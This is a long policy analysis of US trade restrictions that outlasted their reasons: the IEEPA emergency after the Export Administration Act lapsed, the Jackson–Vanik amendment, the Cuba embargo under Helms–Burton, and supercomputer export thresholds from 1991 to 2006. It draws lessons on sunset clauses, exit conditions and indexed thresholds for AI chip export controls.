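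ECRA replaced most of the old act, but the emergency declared in 2001 continues because Congress kept three sections of that act in force. Sections 11A, 11B and 11C concern sanctions meant to stop the spread of weapons, and ECRA directs the president to carry them out under IEEPA. The president can use IEEPA only during a declared emergency, so the emergency has to continue. Biden (2023) gave this reason in a notice, and Trump's administration repeated it almost word for word in August 2025 in a Federal Register notice of the same title, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025).

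The emergency still officially concerns the expiry of an act that Congress has since repealed. As with the Minuteman force, the measure stayed the same while the reason for it changed, though this time Congress supplied the new reason. The remaining purpose is narrow, and Congress could remove it with a short amendment giving those sanctions a legal basis outside IEEPA. It has not done so, and the emergency has entered its 26th year. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) filed the latest renewal on August 13, 2026, eight years after ECRA became law.

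### The tariff ruling of 2026

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. He had used the law to tax imports from almost every country, according to The New York Times' *What is IEEPA, the Law Trump Used to Levy Tariffs?* (2026). In an order issued the same day, the White House (2026) listed the emergencies behind the tariffs, including ones concerning Brazil, Russia, Cuba and Iran.

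The ruling limits what a president can do during an emergency, but not how easily he can declare or renew one. Ten days later, Trump renewed an emergency over Iran. In August he declared a new one in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), having already declared one on the same subject in May 2020. The November renewal for Iran cited the same section of the NEA as earlier renewals.

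Export controls are also legally safer than tariffs under IEEPA, because the statute expressly lets a president regulate or prohibit exports. A future president could probably still use IEEPA to continue export controls after their own statute had expired.

Earlier cases had also addressed the measures taken during an emergency but not the emergency itself. In 2020, federal courts blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. The TikTok rulings relied on IEEPA's exemptions, including the one for informational materials, while the WeChat ruling relied on free-speech grounds. President Biden later withdrew the restrictions, but the emergency behind them stayed in force. It concerned foreign technology in US communications networks.

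### Whether the sunset clause failed

On one reading, the Export Administration Act shows that sunset clauses fail. The act expired on its set date, but the restrictions stayed in force, and the decision about whether to continue them passed from Congress to the president.

On the other reading, the clause worked as a prompt for Congress to decide whether to renew the act, and Congress chose not to decide. Some evidence from the early years supports this. The 1983 emergency lasted about two months, and the next one ended in 1985 after 15 months. The act then stayed in force for five years. But if the prompt worked, Congress should have responded each time, and its responses got slower. The emergency of 1990 lasted three years, the two that began in 1994 lasted nearly seven years in total, and after 2001 Congress took 17 years to pass a new statute.

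IEEPA's stronger penalties can explain only part of this delay. The largest changes came in 2006 and 2007, when the export control statute had been expired for five years, so they may have prolonged the last lapse but did not start it. The older dispute between exporters and security officials seems a better explanation, because any new bill would have reopened it, while the emergency kept the existing rules in place without a vote.

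Some scholars see IEEPA as a way for presidents to carry out the will of Congress quickly, and on that view, Congress's long silence was a form of consent. Congress did strengthen IEEPA repeatedly, which suggests it had no serious objections to how presidents used it. But its silence is weak evidence of consent, because after *Chadha* it usually needed two-thirds of both houses to overrule the president.

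I think both readings are partly right, but the first matters more for anyone drafting a new law. The expiry date worked fairly well as a prompt for Congress in the 1980s, but it failed every time as a sunset clause because the controls never stopped. Legislators can also ignore a prompt for decades if doing so has no consequences for them. An expiry date on AI chip controls would have the same weakness unless the law also barred the president from continuing the controls under IEEPA.

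That bar would carry a risk, because Congress sometimes misses deadlines for reasons unrelated to a law's merits. Without emergency powers, companies could have exported sensitive technology without a license for weeks during the 1983 lapse, even though Congress eventually decided to keep the controls.

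## Jackson–Vanik and the Cuba embargo: restrictions that outlived their reasons

Some trade restrictions have no expiry date but do have an *exit condition*, something the target country must do before the restriction can end. One example is the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal US tariffs to communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating. Its exit condition was free emigration. Another example, the Helms–Burton Act of 1996, wrote the US embargo on Cuba into statute and set a much longer list of conditions, most about Cuba's political system.

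Russia met the Jackson–Vanik condition by 1994, but the law still applied to it until December 2012. Cuba has not met the Helms–Burton conditions, which have little to do with the original reason for the embargo, Cuba's alliance with the Soviet Union. Both laws show how an exit condition, which is a kind of trigger, can fail even when Congress writes it down in advance.

### The emigration condition

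Countries charge most of their trading partners the same tariffs. The United States calls this treatment *normal trade relations*, and goods from countries without it face higher duties. The Trade Act of 1974, which became law in January 1975, required the president to keep denying normal status to every country that did not already have it. In practice this meant all communist countries except Poland and Yugoslavia. Jackson–Vanik, a section of the act, barred these countries from receiving normal status or US government credit while they denied their citizens the right to emigrate.

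The Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013) describes two ways for a country to qualify:

| Route | What the president must find | How often | How Congress can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Setting the condition aside would encourage free emigration | Every year | Joint resolution |
| Finding of compliance | The country fully meets the emigration condition | Every six months | Joint resolution, on the December report only |

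On either route, the two governments also needed a trade agreement, which Congress had to approve.

The waiver allowed a president to reward a country for moving in the right direction before it had complied. But neither the waiver nor full compliance removed a country from the law's coverage. Even full compliance earned only temporary normal trade status, which in effect had a sunset clause, since a country could lose it if the president stopped repeating the finding of compliance. The restriction itself had no sunset clause, so permanent status required an act of Congress.

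### Eighteen years of compliance

The United States gave Russia normal trade status under a waiver in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union dissolved. From September 1994, Russia qualified under the finding of full compliance. Presidents then had to report twice a year that Russia still complied, and 36 of these reports fell due before Congress changed the law. The Congressional Research Service found virtually no opposition in Congress to extending Russia's status.

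The United States therefore charged ordinary tariffs on Russian goods throughout this period, and the law's main remaining effect was to irritate Russian leaders, who described it as a Cold War relic. They also saw Congress release other former Soviet republics from the law (Kyrgyzstan and Georgia in 2000, Armenia in 2005 and Ukraine in 2006) but not Russia, although Russia had met the same condition.

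Richard Perle, who helped write the amendment as a Senate aide, said at a briefing in December 2011 that policymakers had found it convenient to keep the law as leverage over Russia's behavior in general. Perle was not sympathetic to the Russian government, but he called this "a corruption of the legislation" because the amendment applied only to non-market economies that restricted emigration. The Wilson Center summarized his remarks in *Jackson-Vanik after Russia's Accession to the WTO*.

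The law probably also lasted because it did Americans very little harm. Importers paid normal tariffs, presidents sent their reports, and nobody in Congress faced a deadline. This was a mild form of the ratchet effect, in which members had little reason to repeal the law and could be accused of rewarding Russia's government if they voted to release the country from it.

### What moved Congress in 2012

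The consequences of keeping Jackson–Vanik changed when Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on August 22, 2012, after 19 years of negotiations. WTO members must give one another "immediate and unconditional" normal trade status, and Jackson–Vanik made Russia's status conditional. The United States avoided breaking the rule by declaring that it would not apply WTO agreements to its trade with Russia, but this allowed Russia to refuse to apply many of its own new commitments to American companies.

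A 1992 agreement already obliged Russia to charge American goods the same tariffs as other countries' goods, but American exporters still stood to lose the benefit of WTO rules on matters such as food safety. Russia had cited food safety to block American poultry in 2010. For the first time, keeping Jackson–Vanik hurt an American group with influence in Congress. At the Wilson Center briefing, Randi Levinas of the US–Russia Business Council warned that American companies would be at a disadvantage to competitors from every other WTO member.

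The bill that released Russia from Jackson–Vanik also contained the Magnitsky Act. Sergei Magnitsky was a Russian lawyer who died in pretrial detention, and the act imposed sanctions on people linked to his imprisonment and death. The House passed the combined bill by 365 to 43 on November 16, and the Senate by 92 to 4 on December 6. President Obama signed it on December 14, less than four months after Russia had joined the WTO. The bill also required yearly reports on whether Russia was keeping its WTO commitments, and on American efforts to promote the rule of law there.

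This exchange let members of Congress lift a restriction on Russia without appearing to approve of its government. It also replaced a tariff law about emigration with a measure aimed at a current abuse. Lara Iglitzin, who ran a foundation named after Senator Henry Jackson, the amendment's co-sponsor, had recommended something similar a year earlier. She said human rights groups in Russia agreed that the amendment no longer applied to their country, and she supported visa bans over Magnitsky's death. We can't tell from the votes how many members would have supported the trade provisions alone. But people who want to end an outdated restriction may often need to offer its supporters a newer, narrower one.

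Russia kept its permanent normal trade status for less than ten years. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and on April 7 Congress voted to suspend that status, by 100 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 3 in the House. President Biden signed the bill the next day, about six weeks after the invasion. Lifting the original restriction had taken more than 18 years from the first finding of compliance.

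The speed of the 2022 decision weakens the argument that a government should keep old restrictions because it might need them again and be unable to bring them back. But an invasion is an unusually clear reason to act, and Congress would surely move more slowly against a gradual threat. Chip controls also differ from tariffs, because a restored tariff applies in full to the next shipment, while a restored chip control does nothing about the chips a buyer already has.

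### The countries that remain

Jackson–Vanik still applies to Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, among others, according to *Jackson-Vanik Repeal Gains Momentum as U.S. Courts Central Asia* (Haidar, 2026). All five were part of the Soviet Union in 1974 and inherited a restriction meant for a state that no longer exists. Kazakhstan has met the emigration condition for decades (Kemelova, 2026, *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan*).

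Hardly anyone in Washington now openly defends this. In May 2023 and February 2025, members of Congress introduced bills to release Kazakhstan from the amendment. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, has said that in some cases the amendment is "an absurd relic of the past". At a House committee hearing on September 2, 2026, three of the five witnesses supported releasing Kazakhstan and other qualifying countries in the region, and a fourth encouraged Congress to consider it. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Takes Center Stage in U.S. House Critical Minerals Hearing* (2026) reports that members of both parties agreed.

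They were mainly interested in minerals. Kazakhstan supplies more than a quarter of US uranium imports, and the committee wanted suppliers outside Chinese and Russian control. As with Russia in 2012, the pressure to lift the restriction came from a new American interest and had nothing to do with emigration.

Kazakhstan joined the WTO in 2015, but membership alone has not been enough to produce a vote on releasing it from Jackson–Vanik. It is a much smaller market for American exporters than Russia was. Jimmy Panetta, a Democratic congressman, argues that releasing Kazakhstan would show American commitment "at a very low cost". The low stakes may also explain the delay, since a bill that few people oppose can still have few supporters willing to fight for time on the legislative calendar.

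### The embargo before 1996

The United States restricted trade with Cuba after Fidel Castro's government nationalized foreign property, and on February 3, 1962, President Kennedy extended the restrictions to an embargo on all trade. The Office of the Federal Register's *Proclamation 3447* (1962) cites "the subversive offensive of Sino-Soviet Communism", with which Cuba had publicly aligned itself. In *White House Statement Concerning the Embargo on Trade With Cuba*, Kennedy explained that the embargo would deprive Cuba of the dollars it earned from exports to the United States, making a government closely tied to the Soviet bloc less able to commit aggression or subversion in the Americas.

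This aim was limited and did not require Cuba to change its government. The proclamation set no end date or exit condition, but Kennedy or a successor who thought the threat had passed could have lifted most of the embargo by signing another document.

The embargo's detailed rules, the Cuban Assets Control Regulations, rest on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law. Presidents must renew the law's exception for Cuba every year, and Cuba is now the only country subject to the act in this way. Clinton signed the renewal both before and after Helms–Burton, and every president since has signed it too (Colon 2026, *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year*).

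The latest renewal dates from August 20, 2026, and runs until September 14, 2027. Its only justification, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities* (2026), is that continuing for another year "is in the national interest of the United States". The president can sign the Cuban renewal without identifying any threat, which is an even lower standard than the one for renewing emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, where the president must at least name an emergency.

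The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, ending the alliance that had prompted the 1962 proclamation. Congress responded by tightening the embargo. The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from trading with Cuba and kept unlicensed ships that had traded there out of US ports for 180 days. The embargo's purpose had changed from limiting Cuba's actions abroad to changing how Cuba was governed, a goal that looked more achievable once Cuba had lost its Soviet ally.

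### How Helms–Burton removed the off switch

In February 1996 the Cuban military shot down two American civilian planes, and the Helms–Burton Act became law the next month. Its most lasting provision wrote the embargo into permanent law, including every restriction in the Treasury's regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cuba U.S. Policy in 116th Congress*. The president can no longer lift the embargo without new legislation until Cuba meets the conditions in the act. A law that fixed chip thresholds in statute would similarly prevent the agency that now sets them from changing them.

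Since Congress codified the embargo, the yearly renewal under the Trading with the Enemy Act has mattered much less. If a president let the renewal lapse, the embargo would probably continue, because Congress has separately required it.

The exit has two stages. If a *transition government* takes power in Cuba, the president may suspend the embargo. When a *democratically elected government* follows, the president must end it. To count as a transition government, a government must have done or be doing all of the following:

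1. It has legalized all political activity.
2. It has released all political prisoners and allowed outside investigation of the prisons.
3. It has dissolved the existing state security department.
4. It has publicly committed to free and fair elections within 18 months.
5. It has stopped interfering with Radio Martí and Television Martí, the US government's broadcasts to Cuba.
6. It is making progress toward independent courts, respect for human rights, and independent trade unions and associations.
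7. It does not include Fidel or Raúl Castro.
8. It has given assurances that aid will reach the Cuban people quickly.

The president must also consider factors such as whether the new government has given international human rights monitors access to the whole country. Under the U.S. Code, an elected government must meet the same requirements and some additional ones, beginning with free and fair elections.

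None of the eight requirements concerns Cuba's military, its alliances or its actions abroad. If Cuba disarmed completely and cut every tie with Russia and China but remained a one-party state, it would still be under embargo. The seventh requirement also shows the danger of naming individuals in a law with no end date. Fidel Castro's death in 2016 met half of this requirement without making Cuba any more democratic.

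Under the U.S. Code, Congress can cancel the first stage, the president's suspension of the embargo, by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. The president could veto that resolution, so a suspension would normally survive unless two-thirds of both houses opposed it. The procedure is therefore fairly easy to use once a president has certified that the conditions hold, but the conditions are hard to meet.

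### What presidents can still change

The codified regulations include the Treasury's power to issue licenses, so a president can still permit particular kinds of business while the embargo stays in force. From 2015 the Obama administration used this power to allow more travel, money transfers and telecommunications business. Mondaq's *US declares national emergency on Cuba and announces tariff framework* notes that the president or the Treasury can still update the sanctions, and that presidents at times suspended the part of Helms–Burton that lets Americans sue companies that use property Cuba confiscated from them, before recent policy reactivated it.

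Relief of this kind can end before companies have time to act on it. On January 14, 2025, Biden announced several measures to ease policy toward Cuba. Six days later, on his first day back in office, Trump returned Cuba to the US list of state sponsors of terrorism and restored a list of Cuban entities, many with military links, that Americans may not deal with (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Cuba Policy*, 2025).

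Tightening has gone much further, as the law firm Steptoe describes in *Beyond the Embargo*. In January 2026 Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling the following month invalidated much of that order. In May he issued another order, which relies on *secondary sanctions*, penalties on foreign companies and banks for dealing with Cuba that the older embargo had made little use of. In early June Cuba's central bank suspended Visa and Mastercard transactions because the foreign bank that processed them had cut ties with a Cuban institution.

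Helms–Burton thus lets a president tighten the embargo but limits how far he can loosen it. Even when a court removed one new measure, the president soon found another legal way to achieve the same end. A statute that sets a minimum level of restrictions but no maximum creates a ratchet, because each president can add restrictions but none can go below the minimum.

### Where the embargo stands in late 2026

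US pressure on Cuba is now the most severe in decades. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the Trump administration halted Venezuelan oil shipments, Cuba's main supply since the early 2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Toward Cuba* (2026) cites an estimate from late January that Cuba had enough oil for 15 to 20 days. The country had three nationwide blackouts in March.

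American officials want political and economic liberalization in Cuba, possibly including the removal of President Miguel Díaz-Canel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*. Cuba has passed broad reforms to attract private investment, as Washington had demanded. In August, its UN ambassador asked why the United States was still adding sanctions, according to AP's *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026).

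Economic reform meets none of the eight requirements for a transition government, so it would not by itself allow Trump to suspend the embargo. *U.S.-Cuba Talks Stall Over Diaz-Canel's Ouster Condition, Reports The Atlantic* (Vasquez, 2026) says that the talks stopped because Trump's negotiators demanded that Díaz-Canel leave office. The act does not require this, since it names the Castros but not him. An administration can add its own demands to those in the act, so Cuban officials cannot tell from the law what would bring relief.

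*Five Paths for Cuba After the US Midterms* (Silva, 2026) reports that the United States announced further sanctions on November 5. Later that month, the Cuban embassy in Washington repeated its offer of talks, on condition that the United States respect Cuban sovereignty and stay out of Cuba's internal affairs. The main Helms–Burton conditions all concern those internal affairs, so the two governments do not agree on what they would negotiate.

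Foreign opinion has had little effect on the embargo. The UN General Assembly condemned it in October for the 34th year in a row. But PBS News' *UN condemns U.S. economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* (2026) reports that an American campaign led some countries to vote against the resolution or sit out the vote for the first time.

A Senate bill of February 2026 would lift the embargo, which is written into several US laws. BillTrack50's *United States-Cuba Trade Act of 2026* (2026) lists provisions for repeal in at least four laws, the oldest from 1917 and the newest Helms–Burton. The bill would also remove bans on exports to Cuba under both the old and the new export control statutes.

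### Two exits that failed in opposite ways

| | Jackson–Vanik and Russia | Helms–Burton and Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| First reason for the restriction | Soviet limits on emigration | Cuba's alliance with the Soviet bloc |
| Exit condition | Free emigration | A new government with listed features |
| What the president can do once the target meets it | Grant normal tariffs, subject to regular renewal | Suspend the embargo, then end it |
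| Need for a new law | Yes, to leave the restriction for good | No |
| Result | Condition met by 1994, exit in 2012 | Conditions unmet after 30 years |

Jackson–Vanik had a better condition for lifting restrictions than Helms–Burton does. The condition matched the reason for the law, and outsiders could check it by counting how many people a government allowed to leave. But meeting it did not end the restrictions. Helms–Burton has a better procedure, because the president can end the embargo without new legislation. However, the president can do so only after a change of regime, which the Cuban government has strong reason to prevent.

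A drafter could combine the good feature of each law by choosing a condition that tests whether the original reason still applies, and ending the restriction automatically when that condition is met. For chip controls that rest on a forecast of very powerful AI, the condition would have to concern the forecast. Requiring China to become a democracy, or to stop being a rival, would make the controls resemble the Cuba embargo, because they would continue whether or not the forecast came true.

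The Cuba embargo also rests on a forecast that economic pressure will eventually produce a democratic government. Congress set no deadline for this, so supporters could say in 1996 that the Cuban government was close to giving way, and can say the same in 2026, without having to admit that they were wrong.

### The case for keeping old restrictions

Defenders of both laws reply that a restriction can be useful after its first purpose has gone, and their most practical argument is leverage. The Vandenberg Coalition's *Cuba Primer* (2026), which favors pressure, describes a weakened regime facing an energy crisis and public protest, which would make this a bad time to let up. CBS News' *U.S. embargo, sanctions on Cuba impacting power supplies, access to medicine* paraphrases Rubio as saying that the campaign should make Cuba's leaders feel they have no escape valves.

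Cuba's 2026 reforms give this argument some support, since the government made them under extreme pressure after decades of resisting such changes. But they came after the oil cutoff and the new sanctions, so they are weak evidence of what the older embargo achieved. Steptoe found that the new measures had hurt Cuba's economy but had not produced a deal or the political changes Trump wanted. Some experts doubt that economic pressure alone can bring down the government, partly because Cuba has no organized political opposition.

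Leverage also depends on the target believing that compliance will bring relief. Russia complied for 18 years before an American trade interest finally led to its release, and Kazakhstan is still waiting. Any government that studies these cases would have good reason to doubt an American promise to lift a restriction, unless the law makes the lifting automatic.

The second reply is about human rights. Iglitzin credits Jackson–Vanik with bringing human rights into US foreign policy in a meaningful way for the first time, and Russia's government was still committing other abuses long after it allowed emigration. Perle shared the concern but wanted the United States to challenge Russia directly over issues like political trials and the safety of journalists. Perle's approach seems better, because a country punished under an emigration law for jailing journalists cannot tell from the law what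 to change.

The human rights argument fits the statute much better for Cuba, since the conditions explicitly include political prisoners and basic freedoms. The problem is the effect on ordinary people. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for an immediate end to the measures and warned that they were causing "widespread harm" and endangering lives. The White House replied that the sanctions were aimed at leaders and organizations that threaten US national security (Alvarez, 2026, *US Warns Cuban Regime*). That reply fits sanctions on named officials, but it hardly fits an oil cutoff that leaves whole cities without power.

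Some defenders also worry about the signal that repeal would send. Perle wanted Congress to release Russia from Jackson–Vanik but keep the amendment on the books, because some Russians would treat full repeal as a symbolic victory. The same concern would apply to lifting the Cuba embargo while the present government is in power. The political harm is real, but avoiding it can justify keeping almost any restriction on an adversary forever, whatever the adversary does. The harm also depends on how the restriction ends. A vote to repeal looks like a concession to the target, and members of Congress have to defend it as one. If the restriction ends under a condition that Congress set years earlier, members can say that they are only keeping to the original terms.

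## Supercomputer export thresholds that had to chase the market, 1991 to 2006

Presidents could do little to loosen the Jackson–Vanik amendment or the Cuba embargo without Congress, but they had more freedom with US controls on supercomputer exports. Exporters needed a license to ship computers above a set limit of computing power to certain countries, and the government could raise that limit by regulation. It had to do so repeatedly because computers improved so fast that a limit meant for weapons laboratories' machines soon covered office computers. The limit rose from 195 units in 1991 to 190,000 in 2002, and in 2006 the government replaced the unit of measurement.

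Each limit rested on a forecast that machines above it would stay rare enough to control. Today's AI chip controls use a similar measure, total processing performance.

### What the limit measured

From 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, jointly controlled exports of about ten named models. In 1991 they switched to a numerical definition, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The new definition measured performance in *millions of theoretical operations per second* (MTOPS). Its formula, called composite theoretical performance, combined the speed of a computer's processing elements, the length of the numbers they handled and, to a lesser extent, how fast data moved inside the machine.

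The formula needed only hardware specifications, so licensing officers could rate a computer without running any software on it. However, two machines with the same rating could perform very differently on the same problem. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS Cray supercomputer. Most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

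### The limits

From January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without a license, and tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Tier 2 included South America and South Korea. Most of the debate was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| In force from | Limit (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
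|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (tier 2: 10,000) |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (tier 2: 20,000) |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers (tier 2: 33,000) |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, civilian and military buyers (tier 2: 45,000) |
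| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 (tier 2 merged into tier 1) |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

The figures up to 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues, and most of the later ones from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The tier 3 limits for August 1999 and both limits for March 2000 come from the rules, in the Federal Register (1999) and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The limits for October 2000 come from a Commerce Department report, *High Performance Computers* (2002). From 1996, military buyers in tier 3 had a lower limit of 2,000 MTOPS, which rose to 6,500 in early 2000.

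In February 1993, less than two years after the agreement with Japan, a Silicon Graphics employee told President Clinton that her company was already building workstations above the first limit. The administration proposed raising it to 2,000 MTOPS that September, but Japan would accept only 1,500, and that limit took effect in February 1994.

The limit doubled about every 13 months on average between 1991 and 2002, although the comparison is rough because the early limits did not distinguish between tiers. The increases were uneven. The 7,000 MTOPS limit lasted three and a half years, and then the government raised the limit five times in 31 months. CCIA, a computer industry association, called the second of these increases "a temporary reprieve" when the government announced it in early 2000, and the next announcement came about six months later.

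### The two-bound test

The 1996 limits followed the study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Goodman and colleagues. They argued that controls on powerful computers make sense only if some important military problems require such computers, some country of concern can use the results, and governments can control who gets the machines.

These conditions give a lower and an upper bound for the limit:

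- The lower bound is the power of the best machine that governments cannot control, or of the best machine that countries of concern already have, whichever is greater. Governments lose control of a model when it is small, sells in large numbers and reaches buyers through many dealers. The study assumed that this happens two years after the model goes on sale.
- The upper bound is the smallest amount of power, above the lower bound, that an important military use requires.

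Officials who set the limit below the lower bound are trying to stop sales they cannot stop, and if they set it above the upper bound, they give up a military use they could still have protected.

In mid-1995 the lower bound for an enforceable threshold was about 4,200 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues expected it to reach 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. One cluster of military uses, including the processing of radar images, began at about 7,000, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. The sensible range for a threshold in 1995 was therefore 4,200 to 7,000. The Clinton administration chose the top of this range for civilian buyers in tier 3. Its limit for military buyers was 2,000, less than half the lower bound, so by this test it was unenforceable from the start.

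When the lower bound passes the requirement of one military use, export controls can no longer prevent that use, and the upper bound rises to the requirement of the next one. The bounds cross permanently when no important use has a requirement above the lower bound. Any limit high enough to enforce is then too high to block any important use, so the controls are no longer justified, even if the buyers are as hostile as ever.

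Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to overtake the computing needs of most existing uses, because it rises with the market while better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given task needs. Only new uses can keep the upper bound ahead. The researchers expected those to come mainly from military operations, such as processing radar signals aboard aircraft, where there is no room for a large cluster of ordinary computers.

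Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found the controls still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and dependent on machines that governments could still control.

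McLoughlin and Fergusson reprint a list of military uses from the two studies. Some of these uses appear below, each with the first tier 3 limit that exceeded the computing power it needed.

| Military use | MTOPS needed | First higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a strike aircraft | 4,000 to 6,000 | 7,000 (January 1996) |
| Simulation of nuclear blasts | 10,457 to 21,125 | 28,000 (October 2000) |
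| 3D modeling for nuclear weapons | 46,000 to 76,000 | 85,000 (January 2001) |
| Signal processing for multi-line towed sonar | 120,000 or more | 190,000 (March 2002) |

By March 2002 the export limit was above the minimum computing power stated for every use on the full list. Either officials knew of newer uses that needed more power, or the control no longer prevented any of the uses that the studies had identified.

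### How a fixed limit ages

Suppose ordinary machines now have power *P* and double in power every *d* years. After *t* years they have power *P* × 2^(*t*/*d*). They reach a fixed limit *T* when

*t* = *d* × log₂(*T*/*P*).

With the study's lower bound of 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995, a limit of 7,000 and a doubling time of 18 months, *t* is 1.1 years. Ordinary machines would therefore have reached the limit in the summer of 1996, about half a year after it took effect. Goodman and colleagues expected this to happen in 1997, because they forecast a slow year followed by a jump as new models matured. The formula assumes smooth growth, so it is only a rough guide over short periods.

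Raising a limit gains little time because the time it lasts grows only logarithmically. Doubling the limit adds one doubling period, which is 18 months here. To last three and a half years, as the 7,000 limit had to, a limit must start at about five times the power of ordinary machines. In 1995 that would have meant roughly 21,000 MTOPS, far above both clusters of military uses. No single limit could have stayed above the lower bound for that long without immediately giving up control over those uses.

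The formula also estimates when the bounds cross, if *T* is the computing power that the most demanding military use requires. For the towed sonar, which needs 120,000 MTOPS, it gives 7.3 years from mid-1995, or late 2002. But the study's own forecast that the lower bound would pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade implies a doubling time of about 2.3 years, which moves the crossing to about 2006.

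When officials do nothing, the export threshold covers more ordinary computers each year as computers get faster. The control becomes broader and harder to enforce without anyone deciding that it should.

One remedy is to *index* the limit so that it rises automatically. The Export Administration Act of 1979 originally allowed something close to this. According to the U.S. Code's *National security controls*, the Commerce Department could provide for yearly increases in performance levels, and goods below the new level would come off the control list unless another agency objected and Commerce agreed with the objection. Congress rewrote the passage in 1985. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended indexing.

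Indexing would have avoided the long freeze after 1996, but it also depends on a forecast. If the limit is set to double every two years and computer performance actually doubles every 18 months, then after four years the limit has risen fourfold and performance more than sixfold. An index that follows the market is also not tied to the upper bound, so it would eventually raise the limit above the performance needed for every military use on a fixed list.

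### The waiting period

The 1996 rules left more of the screening to sellers. License applications fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). Russia then obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) reports that such cases prompted Congress to act.

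The defense act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997, required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the seller needed a license. The president could raise this *notification level*, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. Removing a country from tier 3 took 120 days. The report had to cover three subjects:

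1. how far other countries already sold computers of the proposed power
2. all the significant military uses of such computers
3. the effect of those uses on US national security

The study forecast that uncontrollable machines would reach about 7,600 MTOPS by the time Congress wrote a threshold of 2,000 into the law. *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, from the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, replied that the burden was small because American companies were then exporting only about two computers a week that the provision would cover. That was a fair answer in 1997, but it depended on powerful machines remaining rare.

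If performance doubles every 18 months, ordinary machines gain about 26 percent in 180 days. In August 1999 the administration raised the license limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 MTOPS, but sellers still had to give notice of anything above 2,000 until early 2000, when the notification level rose to 6,500. To offset half a year of growth, officials would have had to propose about 8,200 instead of 6,500. The law made this difficult because their report had to address what other countries were selling at the time.

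Computer exporters wanted a shorter wait, but some security officials had serious concerns about shortening it, according to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000. That October, Congress cut the wait to 60 days, which reduces the gain to about 8 percent. The shorter period applied only to new reports, so an increase to 28,000 MTOPS that the president had submitted in August still had to wait the full 180 days. It took effect on February 27, 2001. By then the president had submitted another increase under the new rule, to 85,000 MTOPS, and it replaced the 28,000 level three weeks later, on March 20, according to the Commerce Department's archived page *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*.

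Still, the waiting period did much less damage than infrequent reviews. In the three and a half years that the 7,000 limit stood, ordinary machines would have become about five times as powerful. More than half of that time had passed before the act became law, and the act allowed the president to submit a new level at any time. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every 12 months and observed that the government usually put off reviews until industry pressure became intense.

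Some delay also made sense because a government cannot easily take back an exported computer. The United States negotiated with Russia for two years over the 16 IBM machines, and Russia eventually moved them to a commercial center in the same city. A 60-day wait, at a cost of 8 percent, seems reasonable for a chance to catch such a mistake.

The same act required officials to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. This threshold stayed fixed even if the president raised the notification level, until Congress linked the two in October 1999. In January 2002 the department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to warrant export controls.

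### The auditors' criticism

GAO repeatedly objected to the way officials justified higher limits. In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out how particular countries might use powerful computers for military purposes, or how much computing power they would need. McLoughlin and Fergusson summarize later findings that officials had based their decisions on what was available for sale without assessing the risk to national security, and that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

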